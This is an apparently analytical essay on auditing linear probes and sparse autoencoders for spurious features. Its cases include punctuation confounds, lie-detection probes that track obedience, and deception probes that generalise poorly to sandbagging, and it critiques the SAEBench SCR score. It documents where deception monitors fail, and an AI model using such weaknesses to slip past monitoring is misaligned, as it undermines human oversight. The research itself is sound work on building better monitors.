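The earlier worked example at q = 0.9 shows why. The probe's weight on the initials was only 0.57 times its weight on deception, but its score responded 1.7 times as strongly to the initials as to deception. An accurate description of w would therefore rank deception above the initials.

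One way to correct for this is to multiply w by the covariance matrix Σ of the activations. The result, Σw, is the direction in which activations tend to move as the probe's score rises. In the example, the initials component of Σw is 2.4 times the deception component, so a reader should notice the initials. But for a probe that uses only the deception coordinate, with w = (1, 0), the same training passages give Σw = (2, 2.4). This vector still points more towards the initials, because they usually accompany deception, so a reader given it would report a feature that the probe doesn't use.

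The experimenter could avoid this false recovery by calculating Σ on passages where the script has added initials to a random half of each class. Σw would then contain the initials only if the probe gave them weight. An auditor can't do this without knowing what was planted. She could use ordinary text instead, but initials would be too rare there to affect Σ much, so the correction would no longer make them stand out.

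## Spurious features found in probes that nobody had tampered with

The initials "J.R." are easy to plant and easy to check for. Accidental confounds may be harder to find. Researchers have reported several in language-model probes. These were unintentional, unlike the gender association that Marks and colleagues built into their data to test SHIFT.

### Full stops in ChatGPT's texts

Kantamneni and colleagues found a spurious feature in one of the 113 datasets they had collected for training probes. The dataset contained human and ChatGPT writing, and they ranked SAE latents by the difference in average activation between the two classes. One latent near the top separated the classes with an AUC of 0.82 but was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. They then counted the last token of each text and found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts more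 often ended in a space.

If the latent were on for every text that ends in a full stop and off for all others, an AUC of 0.82 would mean that the share of texts ending in a full stop differed by 64 percentage points between the classes. The latent's activations are graded, so this is only a rough guide to how strong the association was.

Nobody had suggested punctuation to the researchers, so this was open discovery. But the latent's automatic label was "statistical or numerical data and measurements". They found the full stops by looking at the texts that activated the latent. A tool that reported only the label would have missed them.

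They then showed that the same evidence was available without an SAE. They ran an ordinary logistic-regression probe for the task over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile and listed the tokens with the highest average scores. At least six of the top ten contained a full stop. However, they already knew what to look for. The top ten also included the letter Q and a marker for the start of a text, and an auditor who didn't know the answer might well have followed up one of those. The SAE therefore added little here, and mostly convenience. Kantamneni and colleagues also argue that an SAE can reveal several features of varying importance, whereas a probe's top tokens point only to the most important one.

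The simpler method, listing the top tokens, is better in one respect, because the list depends on the probe, while a ranking of latents by the difference between classes does not.

The same search turned up other problems:

- A latent that seemed to track the length of the text separated the classes in three news-topic datasets with an AUC of about 0.99. Its label was about mathematical and programming notation.
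- A latent for strings of numbers picked out headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.78.
- In CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, many labels looked wrong. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of 1,000 labels.

The CoLA problem is label error rather than a spurious feature, and the 25% estimate may be too high. One of the supposedly mislabelled sentences is "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is grammatical. An ordinary probe also revealed the suspicious labels, though the best single latent agreed with the language models' corrections more often than the probe did.

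Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to automate judging which latents are spurious. They gave the language model o1 the labels of eight latents from a probe that detects the phrase "living room", and asked it to rank them by relevance, knowing that the test sentences would be in French. It ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and a latent for scientific experiments last. On the French sentences, the last-ranked latent had the highest AUC, at 0.648, compared with 0.640 for the first. All eight did badly, so the difference means little, but the labels were a poor guide to which latents would work on new data.

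### Question marks among the harmless requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests with harmful intent. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a set of prompts for testing safety training, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. One of the latents that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. Alpaca included questions, but every harmful prompt was an instruction. The sets also differed in formatting, such as how often a prompt ended in a bracket.

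The team removed these differences before the main comparison. It trained dense probes, which use the whole activation, and sparse probes, which use only a few SAE latents. It then tested both on requests from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. (A jailbreak is text meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request.) Some harmless test prompts contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

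The dense probe had an AUC of about 0.999 on the new data. Sparse probes with enough latents did almost perfectly on the original kind of data but clearly worse on the new data, partly because the SAE loses relevant information. Even a dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions lost 0.048 of AUC on the new data, compared with 0.002 on ordinary test data.

Smith and colleagues note that cleaning the data may have favoured the dense probe, which would presumably have learned the question marks and formatting cues otherwise. That is plausible, but a sparse probe would probably have learned them too. One of the team's methods chose the latents that differed most between the classes, and the question-mark latent would have been a strong candidate. With only a few latents to use, the sparse probe might even have relied on question marks more than the dense probe. The SAE's advantage was that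 a person could read its latents and fix the data, which helped both kinds of probe.

Training both probes on the uncleaned data would have shown how much the cleaning mattered and whether either probe relied on question marks at all. The researchers describe the SAE as a tool for examining data as much as models, and suggest that someone could use an SAE from a small model to check the training data for a probe on a larger one.

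The team is also unsure how much they needed the SAE. They say they might never have noticed the questions with linear probes alone, unless they had read the data, but elsewhere they think they could plausibly have found the problems by other means with more time. Reading a few dozen prompts from each set would probably have been enough. They treated the result as one reason to put less effort into SAE research.

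### Lie detectors that track obedience

The confounds in lie-detection probes were found differently. Von Klinski and colleagues saw existing probes fail under role-play prompts and then built their three named tests.

The prompt for the likelihood test contains a quiz that awards a point for each wrong answer. After 16 rounds, nearly all answered wrongly, the model assigns near-certain probability to another wrong answer. In the researchers' ordinary role-play data, by contrast, the honest answer was the more likely one in 83% of pairs, which makes likelihood a natural confound with an agreement rate of about 0.83.

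In the belief test, the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. According to the prompt, her reply may or may not agree with this belief, so her belief is separate from any instruction to state it. The compliance test uses the sums with the right answer in the wrong brackets.

The table gives AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B for some of the probes.

| Probe's training data | Shared role-play prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
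|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
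| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Retrained probe | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The compliance scores are remarkably low. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that a false statement resembles a broken instruction in the model's activations because developers train models to be honest. The first row of the table supports something like this. Its training data contained only plain statements, so obedience to an explicit instruction could not have predicted the labels. The more likely cause is that the directions for truth and compliance overlap, as Klein found for opinions of food and service. If so, reading the training statements would not have revealed the confound.

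The link between compliance and the failures under role-play is less clear. Answering truthfully means disobeying the role-play prompt, so a probe that tracks obedience should fail under that prompt. But the probe with the lowest compliance score in the table, 0.032, scored 0.901 under the shared role-play prompt. For the model, obeying a rule about brackets may be quite different from staying in character.

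The confounds also vary by model. With the same training dataset, that probe's compliance score was 0.032 on Llama, 0.989 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.355 on Gemma 4 31B. An auditor who finds a confound in one model's probe therefore has to test for it again in another model's probe.

When von Klinski and colleagues put the same true and false answers after an ordinary helpful-assistant prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 instead of 0.328. This control rules out the simpler explanation that the probes fail whenever researchers insert an answer the model would not have given, so the relationship between the prompt and the answer must matter.

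### What fixed the lie detector

The retrained probe learned from simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, plus questions with a misleading instruction. One prompt, for example, tells the model to answer "No" to every question and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both "Yes" and "No" as answers, labelled by whether they are true. In every one of these questions, the true answer disobeys the instruction and is also unlikely, because the model gave the false answer more than 99% of the probability. The researchers say that perfect scores on tests of the same conflicts are therefore unsurprising.

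They also changed the original statement probe one step at a time, which is more informative.

| Version of the probe | Shared role-play prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original, reads the last token of the statement | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Reads the marker at the end of the model's turn | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Adds the chat format | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Adds questions with misleading instructions | 0.976 | 1.000 |

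Most of the improvement under role-play came from reading a different token, before anyone had dealt with compliance. The misleading instructions then fixed the compliance problem completely and added another 0.09 under role-play. So compliance probably explains part of this probe's failure, but reading the wrong token explains more.

The retrained probe still has weaknesses. On Gemma 3, its AUC fell to 0.693 when the model played a wizard from the Harry Potter books, and under the shared role-play prompts it did slightly worse on average than the probe trained on replies to the same prompt.

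### A reasoning probe that may only read the format

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to tell deductive, inductive and abductive questions apart (abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation). Each type of question came from its own benchmark, as is common in this research. The probe was 100% accurate, but this design is flawed because a probe that recognised only the benchmark would be equally accurate.

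To test this, they used regression to predict each activation from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction from the activation and retrained the probe. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, and they conclude that the original accuracy came entirely from format.

This doesn't follow, because the benchmark and the label are the same variable. Each activation is h = μ_k + e, where μ_k is the average for reasoning type k and e is the rest. A regression on the benchmark predicts almost exactly μ_k, so subtracting its prediction leaves only e, which averages zero for every type. With balanced classes, logistic regression then does best with all its weights at zero. The fall to chance would happen whether the averages differed because of format, reasoning or anything else. Sahoo and colleagues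 concede that the method may remove real signal, and they leave for later a version that subtracts only the effects of the number of options and the response length.

They also report that a classifier given only the number of options was right 33.3% of the time. That figure looks wrong, because abductive questions had two options and the others had four, so the classifier should have been right about two thirds of the time.

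They also tried to change how the model reasons by shifting its activations from one type's average towards another's. This corrected 40% of the wrong answers, compared with an average of 32% for random shifts of the same size. Five of the 20 random shifts did at least as well, but with at most 15 questions, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The experiment also tests how the activations affect the model, not what the probe detects in them.

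Format is still a likely explanation, since the benchmarks differ in many obvious ways. To show that the probe relies on format, someone would have to rewrite the questions in a common format or find deductive and inductive questions within one benchmark. Either would be much harder than adding or deleting initials with a script.

### Asking a language model which directions look superficial

None of these researchers had a language model look for confounds in the directions that a probe weights most heavily. Yoo and Skapars (2026) come close in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a deception probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 231 role-play responses, then tested it on other kinds of deception. Its AUC was only 0.706 for a trader's reports about insider trading and 0.606 for sandbagging.

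To find out why, they split the training activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. For each of the top 100, GPT-5-mini read the eight responses with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, and described the contrast. It also rated from 1 to 10 how useful the direction would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They told it to mark down surface cues, but not which cues to expect.

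The researchers ranked the components by the size of the probe's weight times the component's standard deviation, which avoids the mistake of judging them by weight alone. Four of the top five were rated 3 or 4. Their descriptions mention a forceful style and replies with an explicit "No", both plausible confounds in a small set of role-played lies.

A new probe that used only the 19 components with the top rating in two runs had an AUC of 0.881 for the insider-trading reports and 0.662 for sandbagging. This is encouraging, especially since the selection used no examples from the new datasets. But Yoo and Skapars didn't compare these 19 with random sets of 19, only with the 19 components of highest variance and the 81 left over. They also note that they did no causal tests, so nobody has checked whether adding an explicit "No" changes the original probe's output.

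The ratings were not very consistent either. The model described several components as a contrast between denying and admitting something, but gave them ratings of 3, 4 and 6. It also gave a 3 to two of the five components that were useful on more than one of the new datasets.

### How the confounds came to light

| Suspected confound | What led to it | Evidence that a probe relies on it |
|---|---|---|
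| Final full stop | Reading the top latents | The probe scores punctuation highly; no edits |
| Question marks and brackets | Reading the top latents | None, because the team cleaned the data first |
| Obedience to instructions | Failure on new data, then a guess | Scores far below chance when truth and obedience conflict |
| Benchmark format | Noticing a flaw in the design | None that separates format from reasoning |
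| Explicit "No" and forceful style | Failure on new data, then a language model's descriptions | High weights; no edits |

The confounds that people found by reading latents were simple marks in the text, and people could confirm the association by counting. These confounds are also the most similar to planted initials. Obedience depends on how an answer relates to its prompt, and researchers found it only after a failure on new data and a good guess. But the evidence that a probe relied on a confound is strongest for obedience, because the researchers had a specific feature in mind and could build a test for it.

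Failure on new data can also reveal that something is wrong without indicating what, as with the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4.

These cases can't provide a hit rate for any method, since they include only the confounds that somebody noticed.

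## What a planted feature cannot show about a discovery tool

Planting solves the problem of unnoticed confounds, because the experimenter knows which features a tool misses as well as which it finds. But a benchmark built on planted features can still measure discovery badly, or measure something else. The best-documented example is a score for comparing SAEs.

### A score for removing a named feature

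SAEBench is a widely used set of tests for SAEs, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe in *SAEBench*. One of its scores, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), automates the SHIFT experiment on professors and nurses:

1. Train a probe on biased data, such as biographies of male professors and female nurses.
2. Train a second probe to predict gender, and rank the SAE's latents by the size of their contribution to this second probe's score.
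3. Set the top n latents to zero and test the first probe on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

The score is

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base),

where A_base is the biased probe's accuracy before the removal, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained on profession without the bias. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that the removal repaired the probe completely. The benchmark uses four pairs of professions with gender as the confound, and four pairs of Amazon product categories with the sentiment of the review as the confound.

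The second step requires gender labels, so SCR tests for a feature that was named in advance. Nobody has to notice or describe the probe's reliance on gender.

The accuracies that Marks and colleagues reported for SHIFT on Gemma show how poorly this formula can measure discovery. Removing the rejected latents without retraining would score (76.0 − 67.7) / (95.0 − 67.7), or 0.30. The probe limited to profession keywords would score 0.82, even though nobody had looked for a confound.

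An earlier version came closer to open discovery. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) ranked latents by their effect on the biased probe, then removed those that a language model judged unrelated to profession. Choosing the latents this way required no gender labels. But the language model rated each latent against a list of concepts that apparently included gender, since the researchers report its agreement with human ratings for gender as well as profession. SAEBench left out the language model judge to avoid its cost and possible biases.

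SCR can still show whether an SAE isolates gender in a small group of latents. This matters for discovery because a tool that reads latents will have difficulty reporting a feature that the SAE has mixed with others. Researchers also use SCR to compare methods. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, uses it to test whether combining several SAEs works better than using one.

### Chanin's audit of the score

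In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested whether SCR and five other SAEBench scores can distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. Chanin also co-authored SAEBench.

To measure noise, he ran each evaluation five times on the same published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. To test whether the scores reflect SAE quality, he used artificial activations from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench*, which combine 16,384 known directions. Some of the features these directions represent depend on others, as "dog" depends on "animal". He trained 35 SAEs on this data and compared their SCR scores with how closely their latents matched the true directions.

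| Latents removed | Average score, Gemma SAE | Noise, as a share of the score | Rank correlation with true quality, artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.174 | 4.4% | +0.65 |
| 100 | 0.364 | 4.5% | −0.15 |
| 500 | 0.351 | 6.2% | −0.64 |

With ten latents removed, two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by 0.031, almost a fifth of the average score, for the difference to be meaningful. By Chanin's formula, averaging five runs for each SAE would lower that threshold to about 0.012.

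Averaging out the variation from training the SAEs takes more compute. When Chanin trained four variants of one architecture three times each, a different variant had the best score each time.

The negative correlations are more serious, because they mean that better SAEs score worse. One likely reason is that a good SAE needs only a few latents to represent gender. If the test removes 500, most of them have little to do with gender, and removing them damages the probe's information about profession. An SAE that spreads gender over hundreds of latents loses less of that information.

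Karvonen and colleagues had already warned in *SAEBench* that their comparisons break down at 500 latents, and their main results use 20, where Chanin's correlation was still positive. But even at ten latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true directions and activations.

Chanin also tracked four SAEs during training on 1.5 billion tokens. As training went on, the score fell for two of them with ten latents removed and for all four with 50 or more removed, although their reconstructions kept improving. Karvonen and colleagues had reported in 2024 that the score generally rose during training. Both results could be right, because the 2024 SAEs got 85% of their score in the first 20 million tokens, while Chanin measured the trend only after the first 100 million.

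The SCR score is still meaningful. In one of Chanin's checks, a trained SAE scored 0.208 and one with random weights scored −0.002. Shuffling the trained SAE's directions also reduced SCR to about zero, but barely changed its scores for sparse probing and interpretability, because those tests don't use the directions.

Chanin advises against using SCR to evaluate SAEs, which seems right for choosing between similar SAEs but less so for detecting a useless one. His evidence that the score behaves differently on different artificial data is weaker. The correlation at ten latents ranged from −0.10 to +0.90 across three variants of the data, but with only five trained SAEs per variant, chance could easily produce that range.

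The perfect SAE is a useful control for any planted test. Before scoring a tool, the experimenter should submit the correct answer as if it were the tool's report. If the correct answer doesn't get the top score, the test needs fixing.

### Features that someone could describe

Even a well-scored test covers only the features that somebody thought to plant. An experimenter who plants initials, a tone or a topic can already describe the feature, but a real probe may rely on something that has no convenient name. In their 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they can overlook important latents because they rely on human concepts.

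A network's concept may also differ slightly from the human one. Suppose the network represents "initials at the end of a formal letter" rather than "J.R.". Under a strict matching rule, a tool that reports this concept accurately might fail, while a tool that has learned to name common formatting errors might pass.

Testing only features that people can describe is partly justified, because an auditor's report has to make sense to a person. But an auditor could still usefully report that "the probe relies on something that these 50 passages share" without being able to say what that is.

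A better reply is to plant features without choosing a description. The experimenter could take a random direction in another model's activations and select passages so that their position along it usually agrees with the label. She could then score a report by whether a reader can use it to predict which side new passages fall on. Chanin's artificial tasks similarly use arbitrary combinations, such as "features 12 and 123, or feature 1,037". Some of these plants would have no short description, so a miss would be weak evidence against the tool, but the experimenter could still measure how quickly recovery declines as features become harder to describe.

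### Clean plants and messy confounds

Natural confounds such as hedging or obedience overlap with the target, take many forms and are harder to edit than planted features such as scripted initials. The experimenter also discards any probe with a low flip rate, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their classifiers, so the planted features that remain are even less like natural confounds.

The gender association in SHIFT also turned out to be easier to remove than it looked. Samuel Marks, SHIFT's lead author, later pointed to a result in which deleting gendered words from the biographies worked well. He says this makes him less confident that SHIFT would work on a more complicated confound.

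A planted feature can be harder to find than a natural confound. "J.R." is rare in ordinary text, so an SAE may have no latent for it, whereas question marks are common and SAEs represent them well. A tool could therefore miss the initials and still find many natural confounds, so failing the test doesn't always support the usual inference that the tool will probably miss subtler features too. The experimenter needs to vary how common the planted feature is in ordinary text, as well as how strongly the probe relies on it.

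Testing a tool only on simple features can also make it look better than it is. The statistical tests used by Spangher and colleagues caught their footnote mark but only 6 of 68 other criteria recorded as spurious.

### The other features in the same probe

A tool that finds the initials may still miss other features the probe relies on. Planting can even hide a natural confound. Suppose the earlier worked example, with a = 1, b = 3 and q = 1, also has a natural confound of strength 1.5 that agrees with the label 90% of the time. Adding this confound to honest passages without initials gives a flip rate of only 0.2% in the planted probe, while adding it to honest passages gives 47% in the clean twin.

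The probe gives the natural confound the same weight in both cases. But the missing initials now push these passages so far from the threshold that the natural confound can't move them across it. Finding the initials in this probe therefore doesn't show that a tool would find the natural confound in an ordinary probe, where that confound matters much more.

Planting several features of moderate strength would help, and would also allow a rough estimate of how many natural features remain undiscovered. If a tool finds six of eight planted features and nine natural ones that named tests confirm, the estimate is 9 / (6/8) = 12 natural features, of which three remain undiscovered. This assumes that natural features are as easy to find as planted ones, which critics of planted tests doubt, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

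The same nine natural features would count as false alarms if the experimenter accepted only her planted answers. Each needs its own named test, with the same minimum flip rate as the plants. Suppose the tool makes 20 other reports, of which named tests confirm 12, reject five and cannot settle three. The false-alarm share is then between 25% and 40%, whereas accepting only planted answers would put it at 100%. The unsettled reports will often concern tone or meaning, which are hard to edit cleanly. Leaving them out would therefore favour tools that report only simple marks.

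### Tests that the auditor may have read about

SAEBench's professions and product categories are public, as are their connections with gender and sentiment, so a language model may be able to give the answers before it examines a probe.

An auditor can't directly recall a new plant, but it may still guess it, because experimenters tend to think of the same kinds of feature and successful ideas get published. One solution is to choose each plant at random, publishing the procedure but keeping the chosen feature secret. If the experimenter draws from 1,000 quite different features, an auditor that guesses 20 of them has a 2% chance of including the right one. Random selection also stops the experimenter from favouring features that suit her tool.

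Even so, the test isn't fully representative, because an auditor could learn what such pools usually contain and do worse on other kinds of confounds.

### Finding out why a tool missed a plant

A miss can happen because the SAE has no usable latent for the initials, because the tool ranks the right latents too low, or because the language model describes them badly. The experimenter can tell these causes apart after the audit by supplying part of the answer at each stage.

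| Possible cause | Test after the audit | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Use labels for the initials to choose a few latents, then remove them | The flip rate hardly changes |
| Ranking | Find where those latents appear in the tool's list | They fall below the cut-off |
| Description | Show the describer those latents and their top texts | A reader can't identify the initials from the description |

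The dictionary test resembles SCR. Using labels is reasonable here because its purpose is to explain a failed discovery rather than to measure discovery.

A dictionary can fail in a way that looking at a few texts would not reveal. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a latent for a general feature stays off when a more specific latent is active. A latent for words that start with S might activate on 95% of them and stay off for the rest, because more specific latents activate instead. Similarly, a latent for sign-offs might stay off for some letters signed "J.R.". The SAE training objective encourages this because it penalizes two active latents more than one.

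Reader models need different tests because they have no dictionary or ranked list. One option is to train a probe on the reader's own activations, as Bersia and Gaintseva did.

### Do probing tests bear on unknown features?

Researchers also disagree about what a failed test of SAEs shows about discovery. Smith and colleagues tested whether probes limited to a few SAE latents could detect harmful requests in new data, and ordinary probes did better. They chose this task because it was easy to measure, mattered in practice, and seemed to favor SAEs. They expected a probe using only a few latents to pick up fewer spurious correlations, though they later became less sure of this argument.

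Marks challenged their interpretation in an exchange on X, which he copied into the comments on their report. A member of the DeepMind team had said that people originally hoped SAEs would find things nobody was looking for, represent them crisply, and break activations down completely. The researcher said that the first hope "remains promising" but is a weaker claim on its own, and that the team's experiments tested the other two.

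Marks doubted that they had tested even those. He argued that the experiment mainly tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than ordinary ones.

The DeepMind researcher replied that slightly worse results would have been acceptable, but the large gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Either harmful intent was not a real concept in the model, or the SAEs were poor. The researcher also stressed that this experiment alone had not changed the team's mind. SAEs had failed other practical tests too, and they had known problems such as absorption and missing features. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs also failed to beat simpler methods consistently under difficult conditions.

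The harmful-request experiment is only indirect evidence against SAEs as discovery tools, since neither side claims that it measured the discovery of unknown features. Ordinary probes did worse on the SAE's reconstructions, which suggests that the SAE lost information about harmful intent. It could lose information about a confound in the same way. The reconstruction results are better evidence than the performance of sparse probes, which, as Marks rightly says, also depends on other things.

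In the same exchange, Marks puts only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability in finding problems that nobody anticipated, and says he is not sure it is useful for discovering a spurious correlation. He found SHIFT impressive because it could remove gender, once someone knew about it, without labelled data that isolated gender. Another commenter doubted that people would often lack such data, since they could usually put the effort into making it instead.

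SCR tests neither the discovery of gender nor the feature that Marks considers most valuable, removal without gender labels.

### A better test

A stronger design would test many features and check directly whether results on planted features carry over to natural ones. For example, the experimenter could draw 12 features at random from a large pool written by people who don't work on the tool. A quarter could be exact strings, a quarter formatting or length, a quarter tone or argument, and a quarter distributed features, such as a slight preference for short sentences, concrete nouns and the present tense.

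She would plant each feature at three strengths, with target flip rates of about 20%, 50% and 80%. Some features won't reach the higher targets, and she should report how many and which kinds. She would also plant several features at once in a few probes.

If the tool found all 12 features at the highest strength, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its hit rate would be about 78%. If it found six of 12 at the middle strength, the 95% confidence interval would run from 21% to 79%. So 12 features are enough to detect a large difference between strengths but not to rank two similar tools. Counting all 36 probes as independent trials would overstate the evidence, because each feature appears three times.

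The other parts of the test would be:

- At least 59 clean twins with measured flip rates, mixed with the planted probes under neutral labels.
- Simple baselines with the same time and number of candidates. These would include a person reading 50 passages from each class, a comparison of word and punctuation counts, a list of the probe's highest-scoring tokens, and a language model that sees only the passages.
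- Held-out natural confounds. A separate team would examine new datasets with many named tests, confirm that probes rely on the confounds it finds, and keep the list sealed until the audits are over.

The baselines matter because an SAE or an agent can succeed on a task that was already easy, as with the full stops that Kantamneni and colleagues found. Marks mentions another case, in which semantic search was a good baseline in an auditing game.

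The natural confounds test external validity most directly. If the tool finds 75% of planted features with flip rates near 50%, but only 30% of natural confounds with similar flip rates, the planted result greatly overstates how well the tool would do on ordinary probes. If the two discovery rates are close across several datasets, results on new planted features become much more useful. A fair comparison would also match the features by type, since a tool may be good at finding punctuation features and bad at finding tone features, whether they are planted or natural.

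The sealed list would still contain only confounds that the second team could think of and test, so it would probably leave out the strangest ones. A tool's hit rate on one model may not hold for the next, because training data and model architectures change. The design also cannot give a reliable detection rate for features that neither the auditors nor the second team can describe or test, because nobody knows how many there are.
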